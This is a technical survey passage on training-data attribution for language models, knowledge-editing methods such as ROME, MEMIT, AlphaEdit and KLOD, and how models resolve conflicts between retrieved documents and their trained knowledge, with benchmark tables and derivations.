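In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues extended the comparison to a model's entire original training set. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text and traced 5,415 facts with both BM25 and TrackStar, their own influence method. TrackStar reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took up 87 terabytes.

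To measure influence separately from factual support, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average change over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
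|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

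Some of the influential passages suggest how the model may have been guessing. It correctly completed a sentence stating that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California with an Ethiopian name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam.

Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers marked wrong and found a training passage supporting the answer in only 28.5% of cases. Many of those answers were valid alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other influential passages matched the question or answer only in part. So a model may name the wrong museum director even though no training document contains the error, and an auditor would then find no false page to correct.

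The extra training step measures what a passage adds to a finished model, not what the model would have lost if the passage had been left out of its original training. Chang and colleagues couldn't test for that loss because they would have had to retrain the model for each passage. They found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer, so the passages that influence today's much larger systems may more closely match those that state the fact.

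### Benchmarks that separate support from resemblance

Both studies gave BM25 an advantage on real facts because the question and its source tended to share names and phrases. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overlap by consistently replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 found 31% of the supporting documents in its first 50 results, while a method that compared the direction of gradients found 63%. Comparing the model's internal vectors, which takes much less computation, also found 63%. Word overlap had therefore inflated BM25's results in earlier tests. An influence method can still do worse than BM25 if it handles gradients badly, since multiplying them without first scaling them to the same length found only 23%.

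Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, went further and invented all the facts. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and concepts that don't exist, and filtered out any that seemed to describe something real. They then continued training nine open models on the articles and rewritten versions of them, which were the models' only possible source for these facts. They kept five short questions per article out of the training text, and asked the models these questions to get answers to trace.

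Each article also has "anti-documents", which keep the subject, the style and much of the wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. If the original article names the director of an invented museum, its anti-document might describe the same museum in nearly the same sentences without naming the director. A method that only detects similar topics would rank the two about equally, but to score well it has to rank the article that contains the answer higher. Paraphrases of the original count as correct, so a method can't succeed just by recognising the original's exact wording.

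Li and colleagues also disguised the questions by adding irrelevant text, framing them as role-play, swapping words or asking indirectly. They trained a ranking model on pairs of answers and documents, with anti-documents among the wrong examples. Across all models and kinds of question, it placed a correct source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven text-similarity methods, chosen separately for each model and kind of question. The figures were 77.2% and 55.7% on plain questions, but only 17.7% and 12.0% on indirect ones.

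The ranking model was trained on labelled examples from the same invented encyclopedia as the test articles, though not on those articles themselves. An auditor of an ordinary training set has no such labels. The comparison also left out BM25 and influence functions, so it doesn't show whether the ranking model would beat them. The benchmark measures support rather than influence, so it counts an anti-document as wrong even if training on it affected the answer. Li and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't definitively establish causation.

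### Why influence scores miss the right documents

A fact such as Lind's directorship might appear in hundreds of training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this repetition by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varying the number of documents per fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, found about 90% of the true sources. With 50, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

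Much of the trouble came from how the methods calculate a document's score. They normally average over all its tokens, although only a few of these state the fact. The usual loss also shrinks the gradient for any token that the model already predicts confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the model has learned the museum's old press releases so well that it gives "Lind" a probability of 0.99. The usual gradient for that word is then 1% of the log-odds gradient, and the less predictable words around it dominate the document's score. This is the saturation problem from 2022 at the level of single words.

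Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only each document's highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, six methods each found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the true sources. The researchers also tested the new loss on the real facts that Akyürek and colleagues had used, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. With the largest number of documents removed, accuracy on the traced facts fell by 40% using TRAK's new ranking and by 8% using its old one. With both changes, EK-FAC's drop grew from 30% to 46%.

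Retraining provides the most direct evidence of influence in these studies, but they repeated only fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than repeating a model's original training. The benchmark of invented facts also used single-token answers. Repetition causes the same difficulty as duplicate entries in a retrieval store. If 300 news stories name Lind, leaving out any one of them would hardly change the model. Adding up the 300 scores doesn't solve this because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, the sum of document scores need not equal the effect of the group. An auditor who wants to know the stories' combined effect has to test them together.

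### When the training data are closed

All these methods need the training documents, which the developers of most commercial models don't release. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, examined how much an outsider can do without the model. An outsider who knows the type of network can train a substitute of the same type on the same data and use it to calculate influence scores. These scores were useful approximations even when the substitute differed in size from the original. When the substitute was a different type of network, its scores didn't match the original's, even if the outsider could query the original model and train the substitute on its answers.

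But all those experiments assumed full access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that losing access to the data harms the task more than losing access to the model, because there are then no known documents to score. The remaining option is membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. The auditor needs to have a suspect document already, and the method tests whether the model trained on that document, not whether the model learned the fact from it.

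The museum's auditor could still search the public web for pages that name Lind. The results would include plausible sources, but the developer may have filtered those pages out or trained on older versions of them. Google's Gemini app can compare parts of an answer with current search results, but Liu and colleagues note that these results aren't the same as Gemini's training data, which makes them less useful for studying what the model learned. An outsider also can't show that a false statement was absent from a closed training set, so they can't tell whether an error came from the training data or the model produced it without a source. The developer could search the training data on the auditor's behalf. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but an auditor can't use a summary to find the sentence about Lind.

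To trace an answer to a retrieval store, an auditor starts with the few entries in the retrieval log. The log doesn't record which of them the model used, but the auditor can remove one from the store and ask again within seconds. A complete record of the training data would be much longer and the same for every answer, and removing a document from the training data has no effect until someone retrains the model.

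## Correcting a fact in the weights

Retraining a whole model to correct the name of one museum director would cost far more than the correction is worth. A knowledge edit instead alters some of the trained model's weights, or attaches a small module to them, so that the model's output changes for that one fact and stays the same for everything else. Most editing methods take the request as a triple of subject, relation and object. The museum's request replaces (Halden Museum, director, Lind) with (Halden Museum, director, Reyes).

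### What an edit should achieve

Researchers test an edit with four kinds of question.

| Property | Test question | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the director of the Halden Museum? | Reyes |
| Generalization | Who runs the Halden? | Reyes |
| Portability | Where did the Halden's director study? | The place where Reyes studied |
| Locality | Who directs the museum in the next town? | The same answer as before |

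Studies measure locality in different ways. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, count an answer as a success if the edit leaves it unchanged, even if it was wrong. Other studies count only correct answers. Locality scores are therefore comparable within a study but often not between studies.

Portability is the hardest property to define. For example, the museum's triple doesn't settle who now holds the seat on the city's arts board. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem mathematically. An edit request covers only its own sentence, so infinitely many models would fit that sentence perfectly and still disagree about compound questions it doesn't contain. An edited model's answers to those questions depend on what it learned before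 the edit and on details of the editing method.

The problem is worse for false facts, which many benchmarks use so that the model can't already know the answer. CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 such edits, includes the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. No one can look up whether he would still have shared a Nobel Prize in physics if that were true. The benchmark MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) narrows the problem by using questions that follow a fixed chain of facts, such as who is married to the head of a certain government. An edit changes one or more links, and the remaining links come from existing records. Even so, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues had to remove logically invalid edits from MQuAKE before using it in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026).

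When an edit reflects a real change in the world, someone can find out what else has changed. But an editor who wants the model to be right about the arts board has to establish the facts about the board separately and probably make a second edit.

### The rank-one update

ROME, the method Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, changes one feed-forward matrix $W$. Tracing scores turned out to be a poor guide to which layer to edit, but the update works without them. $W$ takes a key vector $k$ for the subject and produces a value vector $Wk$, which the layer adds to the running vector. ROME has three steps.

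1. **Find the key.** The engineer runs the model on text ending in "Halden Museum" and saves the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. Earlier words affect this vector, so ROME averages it over about 50 short random openings. The result is $k_*$.
2. **Find the value.** With the weights fixed, an optimizer searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Reyes" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term penalizes changes in how the model completes "Halden Museum is a", so that the museum remains a museum.
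3. **Change the matrix.** ROME calculates a new matrix $\hat W$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles, let the columns of $V$ be their values, and write $C=KK^\top$. ROME assumes that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit, which means that $WC=VK^\top$. It then solves

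$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_*=v_*$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the condition, the solution satisfies $\hat WC=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the new value and the current one. The factor $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how much the output changes for each input. The change is "rank one", meaning that it moves every output along the same line, by different amounts. No one has a list of the keys the layer learned in training, but the formula depends on them only through $C$, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text.

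A small example shows how an edit spreads. Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, and $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so every key comes out unchanged. The Halden's key is $(1,0)$ and the new value is $(0,1)$. The gap is $(-1,1)$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

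The Halden's key now gives $(0,1)$, as intended. But the edit also changes the output for a second museum, whose key is $(0.6,0.8)$, from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$, when it should have stayed the same. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the second museum's output shifts by 0.6 times the change made to the Halden's. The output for $(0,1)$, a key at right angles to the Halden's, doesn't change.

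In a real model, $C$ differs from the identity and shifts the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. If $C$ had the value 10 along the second museum's direction and 1 at right angles to it, the second museum would receive only about 0.09 of the change. This works on average over Wikipedia text, so a rarely mentioned museum with a key close to the Halden's gets little protection.

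On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. With GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, such as other physicists when the edit is about Curie, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Plain fine-tuning also reached 100% on the original prompts but only 40.4% on neighbours. A version that limited the size of the weight changes raised this to 70.3%, but its success on rewordings fell to 48.7%.

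The edited model also wrote text consistent with the new fact. After the edit about Curie, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, which fits a career in medicine but is made up. ROME edits also work in only one direction, so a reversed question needs its own edit.

### Editing many facts at once

A museum network may have hundreds of corrections to make. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to handle them in one batch. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal of storing new pairs while preserving old ones. ROME requires the new value to come out exactly. MEMIT treats it as one more term in a sum of squared errors, which gives a formula for any number of edits. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $M_1$ are the new values, the change is

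$$\Delta=(M_1-WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ plays the role of $C$, multiplied by a factor that determines how much the old keys count. A typical factor is 15,000.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the running vector that layer 8 should have for each subject. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the activations after editing each layer because each edit affects the layers above it.

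Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J.

| Method | New answer ahead | Ahead on rewordings | Neighbours' right answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Each score comes from comparing two answers, so ROME's scores of about 50% are at chance level. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits but was already deteriorating at 32. The fine-tuned model scored well on these comparisons, but the text it generated freely had collapsed into repetition.

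AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a stricter form of protection. Before applying a change $\Delta$, it multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction the preserved keys use. If $PK_0=0$ for the preserved keys $K_0$, then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the layer's outputs for those keys don't change. The next table applies the three approaches to the two-dimensional example. It uses the simplest version of each, with $C_0$ equal to the identity for MEMIT and with the second museum's key as the one that the projection preserves.

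| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Second museum, $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0,1.4)$ | $(0.3,1.1)$ | $(0.6,0.8)$ |
| Third museum, $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0.75,0.25)$ |

MEMIT's compromise gets halfway to the new value and halves the damage to the second museum. The projection protects the second museum completely but disturbs the third, which ROME left unchanged. If the projection had to protect both, it would have no direction left for the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room, but that room shrinks as the number of keys to protect grows.

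Corrections also tend to arrive one at a time, and the damage from successive edits accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied single edits to GPT-J one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse and the model lost earlier edits, though ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT. Some single ROME edits disabled the model completely.

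### Keeping edits in a side memory

Some methods store edits separately and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) attaches a list of keys and values to one layer. Each key is the activation produced by an edited question, and has a radius. When a new question's activation falls within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's stored value. Otherwise the model runs as before. WISE (Wang and colleagues, 2024) copies a feed-forward matrix, trains the edits into the copy, and uses a routing rule to choose between the copy and the original.

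GRACE returns to instance-based learning, but it stores activations instead of text. An engineer can count its entries and delete any of them, but cannot read the vectors. Edits in WISE are less separate because many of them share the copied matrix.

As is usual with nearest-neighbour methods, it is also hard to decide how close a question must be for GRACE to use a stored value. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, GRACE left all unrelated answers unchanged on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. But its reliability was 28.5%, the same as the unedited model's, and it did no better on rewordings, probably because its stored values were hardly ever used. A larger radius would cover more rewordings but also more questions about other museums.

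### How tests overstated success

Many published scores come from a procedure called teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the right answer so far and asks only for the next token. If the right answer is "Ingrid Reyes", the tester supplies "Ingrid" before the model predicts "Reyes", even when the model would have started with a different name. Many tests also cut the output off at the expected length, so a model that writes "Reyes" and then changes the answer to "Lind" still passes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) showed that teacher forcing can overstate success because it reveals part of the answer.

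In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic test. They made 1,000 edits one at a time, let the model write freely until it stopped, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE. FT-M is a standard fine-tuning method, and the last column gives accuracy on unrelated facts.

| Method | Edited question | Rewording | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
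| No edit | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.3% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| WISE | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| GRACE | 5.5% | 3.9% | 37.9% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

After the MEMIT edits, the model no longer answered even unrelated questions. This is a realistic test of using MEMIT for corrections as they arrive, though not a fair test of it as a batch method. AlphaEdit's results varied widely. On CounterFact, the same Llama model answered 61.0% of edited questions correctly after AlphaEdit's edits, while Qwen 2.5 7B answered none correctly.

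Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, report a reliability of 83.4% for AlphaEdit on ZsRE, also with Llama 3 8B. They used teacher forcing and made 3,000 edits in batches. The scoring can't account for the whole difference from 18.7%, since the editing schedules differed too, but anyone choosing a method needs to know how a study obtained its success rate.

### Editing first and consolidating afterwards

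EtCon, the method in the last row of the table, adds a second round of training. The first round fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers on answers that include the model's own step-by-step reasoning, with the new fact as the conclusion. It limits how far each token's probability can move in one edit, which keeps the model close to its previous state. The second round uses reinforcement learning to favour free-form answers that are correct, concise and consistent.

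The second round accounts for most of the improvement. When Li and colleagues added it to ordinary fine-tuning with FT-M, success on ZsRE rose from 16.6% to 62.9%. On an unedited model, it raised success only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Reinforcement learning can make a right answer more likely only if the model already produces it sometimes, so the fine-tuning had apparently stored the facts in the weights without making the model recall them reliably. Tests of unedited models showed a similar gap between storage and recall.

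The reward needs terms for concise answers and for consistency. Without the conciseness term, the model learned to name both the old and the new fact, and without the consistency term, it often gave the right answer and then reverted to the old one. Consolidation also can't repair a model that editing has broken. After AlphaEdit had reduced the Qwen model's score on a third test set to zero, the second round of training left it at zero. EtCon's success rate fell from 73.5% to 58.2% as the number of edits grew from 1,000 to 3,000.

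### Whether the consequences follow

Editing one fact should also change related facts. Cohen and colleagues (2024) called these changes "ripple effects". On MQuAKE, Li and colleagues found that AlphaEdit got 20.4% of the edited facts, 13.9% of two-step questions and 9.5% of four-step questions right. EtCon got 54.1%, 24.2% and 33.3% right, respectively. Before editing, the model had answered 69.1% of the two-step questions and 85.4% of the four-step questions correctly by the old facts, so even the best method left it much worse at multi-step reasoning with new facts than it had been with old ones.

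One cause is that an edit often attaches the new answer to the subject as a whole. Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models a different question about the same subject. The new answer was more probable than the right one in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, up from 2% to 6% before editing. A model edited to name Reyes as the Halden Museum's director might also say that Reyes designed the museum. MEMIT changes what the layer outputs for the museum's key, and the request doesn't specify whether the model should produce "Reyes" only for questions about the director or for any question about the museum.

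Part of the problem comes from the learning rate. Most methods of this kind use a rate of 0.5 to find the new value vectors quickly, but Ye and colleagues found that this pushes the vectors far outside their normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced the unwanted spread more than a published variant of MEMIT designed for that purpose did.

Ye and colleagues also argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about how well edited models infer the consequences of a new fact. Most tests have the model complete a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", with no room to reason first. They instead asked edited models multi-step questions as an ordinary chatbot user would, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact. Editing with ROME raised the score from 3.4 to 55.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.4 to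 65.8 for Qwen 3.5 9B.

Their explanation is that a modern chat model first recalls the edited fact and then uses it in the next step of its reasoning. The edit has to change only the first step, because the model can already combine facts. About 81% of the correct answers from the edited Qwen model followed this pattern. Most answers also scored all or nothing, with 56.7% receiving full marks and 24.2% receiving none. If the museum's model begins "The director of the Halden is Reyes", it can then say where Reyes studied, but if it skips that step, it may still give Lind's university.

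Gao and colleagues had much less success when they edited Qwen3 32B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. All three methods struggled with multi-step questions, especially when the model reasoned step by step. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring. Gao and colleagues also put all their edits into one model, which is harder on ROME in particular. A chat model can apparently work out the consequences of an intact edit, but this doesn't help much after many edits have degraded the model.

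### Fine-tuning done carefully

Early studies treated fine-tuning as a crude baseline because it can disturb anything that shares the same weights. Jeong and colleagues point to two faults in the usual training loss. The loss keeps rewarding a higher probability for "Reyes" long after the model has learned the answer. It also lets training raise that probability by pushing other words down unevenly, which changes their ranking for other questions.

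Their method, KLOD, stops pushing once the new token reaches a probability of 0.85. For a token with probability $p$, the part of the loss that teaches the fact is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

which is zero from that point on. Two further terms penalize changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, and changes in the model's predictions within the question itself. If "Aas" was twice as likely as "Moe" before the edit, it should remain so.

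The next table shows the results for 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B. LocFT-BF is an earlier method that fine-tunes a single matrix, making several passes over all the edits in shuffled batches. KLOD uses the same procedure with its own loss. The last column averages five tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and translation.

| Method | Reliability | Rewordings | Locality | General ability |
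|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

KLOD preserves far more answers than the other methods, but it still changed more than half of those that should have stayed the same. It also handles rewordings less well than LocFT-BF, though raising the probability threshold improves this at the expense of preservation. On the real facts in ZsRE, KLOD scored 86.5% on locality and 86.9% on rewordings. CounterFact is harder because it asks about close neighbours, and a museum with many similar institutions nearby is more like that case.

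These scores use teacher forcing, so success in freely generated text may be lower. The procedure also needs all 3,000 edits at the start. An operator who receives corrections every week would have to save them up or repeat the training with the earlier edits included.

### Training on background stories

Fine-tuning a model on a single sentence teaches it that sentence but not its consequences. To teach those too, an engineer can generate synthetic documents that mention or rely on the new fact as ordinary texts would, and train on them. For the museum, these might be a news report of the appointment, a profile of Reyes and a letter she signs as director. The Gemini experiments by Lampinen and colleagues gave a reason to expect this to work, since adding rephrasings and reversals to the training text let the model use fine-tuned facts much more flexibly.

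Gao and colleagues combine a synthetic story with questions that make the model use it. Gemini 3 writes a short background story about each new fact. The model being edited then recalls related facts that it already knows and writes questions that need both. If the new fact is that the invented Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's, it might ask for the slogan of the company that Sterling leads. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its context. Another copy, the student, usually has only the question and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each word. For a story $c$, a question $q$ and a response $r$, training minimizes

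$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(r\mid c,q)\ \Vert\ p_{\theta'}(r\mid q)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the teacher's weights and $\theta'$ the student's. The measure is zero when the student answers without the story exactly as the teacher does with it.

The method was tested on FictBio, a set of realistic changes, such as new company heads and officials, with invented people in the new posts. The table gives Qwen3 32B's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning.

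| Method | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts | Multi-step questions | Questions needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 76.3% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 99.4% | 90.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

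Plain fine-tuning on several wordings of each question does very well, so most of the full method's advantage over ROME on ordinary multi-step questions doesn't come from the stories. The full method helps most when a question combines several new facts. On MQuAKE's false facts, plain fine-tuning kept only 52.7% of neighbouring facts, compared with 83.3% for the full method.

The method requires a model to write and answer questions for every fact, so it takes much more compute per fact than a ROME edit. A story also contains details beyond the fact. If Gemini invents a previous post for Reyes, the student may learn that too, and the museum would then have to correct it. An editor can reduce this risk by using a real press release instead of an invented story, as Gao and colleagues expect people to do in practice.

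### Editing the weights or supplying the fact

An operator with a retrieval store can leave the weights unchanged and put the corrected fact in the context. Jung and colleagues compared this approach with editing the weights on the same benchmarks. Their system, LightEdit, stores each corrected fact as a sentence. When a question arrives, it retrieves the most similar sentences, and a small trained classifier discards the irrelevant ones before the rest go to the model. LightEdit also lowers the score of the old answer's first token, so the reply is less likely to start with "Lind". If the classifier finds nothing relevant, the unedited model answers alone.

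The table compares it with methods that edit the weights or use a side memory. RIPE is a benchmark based on the ripple effects that Cohen and colleagues described.

| Method | ZsRE: edited question | ZsRE: rewording | ZsRE: locality | RIPE: edited question | RIPE: generalization | RIPE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.5% | 27.0% | 100% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
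| GRACE | 28.5% | 27.1% | 100% | 37.0% | 27.2% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 57.3% | 37.9% | 98.3% | 48.2% | 28.6% |
| LightEdit | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% |

AlphaEdit does nearly as well on the edited questions as putting the correction in the context. The correction in context does better on reworded and unrelated questions, because the model can already read well enough to handle rewordings, and no weights have changed that could affect unrelated questions. The number of edits also matters less. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model once to reason from retrieved corrections. They report 89% on rewordings and 93% on neighbouring facts with 20,000 to 30,000 corrections in the store. Their system can also use a news article directly, whereas ROME and its successors need someone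 to reduce the article to triples.

These comparisons give the store an advantage because it held only clean, current sentences, one for each correction, unlike the Halden Museum's store. The comparisons also leave out KLOD and training on stories, which do much better than AlphaEdit in their own tests. No one has yet compared these two methods with a well-kept store on a shared benchmark.

For a fact like the museum's director, the context is the better place to start. The director will change again, and replacing a sentence takes a minute and leaves a record, whereas a second edit to the weights would add to the damage from the first. Changing the weights is more useful when the system has no store or often fails to search it. It also suits facts that the model needs in the middle of its reasoning but that a search wouldn't target. For example, a visitor who asks which local museums have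 had a woman as director doesn't mention Reyes or the Halden, so a retriever may miss the staff page. In these cases, careful fine-tuning on a batch of settled facts has the best supporting evidence. An operator who has to remove the old answer completely needs unlearning methods and separate tests.

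## Which source wins when the weights and a retrieved document disagree

An editor who corrects the museum's staff page relies on the model to follow the page instead of its weights. When the two give different answers, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. This happens whenever a visitor asks who the director is, because the staff page names Reyes and the weights favour Lind.

### The standard experiment

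Most studies begin with a closed-book question and record the model's answer. The researcher then repeats the question with a document that gives a different answer. The model can follow the document, repeat its earlier answer or do neither, for example by declining to choose. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives the usual summary figure, the memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

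Here $p_o$ is the number of questions on which the model kept its original answer, and $p_s$ is the number on which it gave the document's substitute. If an auditor asks 100 questions about changed facts and gets 30 original answers, 60 substitutes and 10 answers that are neither, the ratio is 30/(30 + 60), or about 0.33.

The ratio leaves out "neither" answers, which can be common. It can also be misleadingly low, because a model that does not know the original answer will seem to follow documents faithfully. Careful studies therefore keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a document.

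### Why the early results disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the right answer and replaced it with another name or number. Their models kept the original answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and their models followed a single such passage about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the gap to how coherent the documents are. If someone replaces "Lind" with "Moe" in an old profile, the rest of the page still describes Lind's career, and the model may detect the mismatch. A passage written about Moe from the start has no such mismatch to detect.

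This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it directly. The 2021 models also kept their original answers more often on questions similar to those they had trained on, so training on the question set may explain part of the 47%. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, provide more direct evidence. They replaced a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, and the document's answer became more probable in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 19 percentage points. But the passage was also much longer than the sentence, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of coherence.

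Which source wins also depends on the type of answer. Longpre and colleagues found that their model was more likely to accept a substitute for a name than for a number or date. When they replaced a number with a piece of text, which was obviously wrong as an answer, the model kept the original at least 83% of the time.

Changing every document doesn't always remove the old answer. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models still gave the original answer in 2% to 15% of cases after the researchers altered all the evidence. When they altered only some of it, the models tended towards the original answer. The museum's store matches this second case while its old press release remains unmarked, because Lind is the answer in both the release and the weights.

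### Three situations with different results

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies have mixed up three situations. In the first, the model receives a document and a question, and the winning source depends most on the document's quality. In the second, the model has already given its own answer when the document arrives, and the winner depends most on how firmly training established the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

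He tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was a single sentence that confidently stated a false answer. For the second situation, he placed the model's closed-book answer in the conversation, told the model that a new source disagreed, and asked again. The third situation used 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer.

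| Model | Document alone, well-known subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

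When he told the models to use only the document, all five did so every time. The instruction therefore had a much larger effect than anything else he varied.

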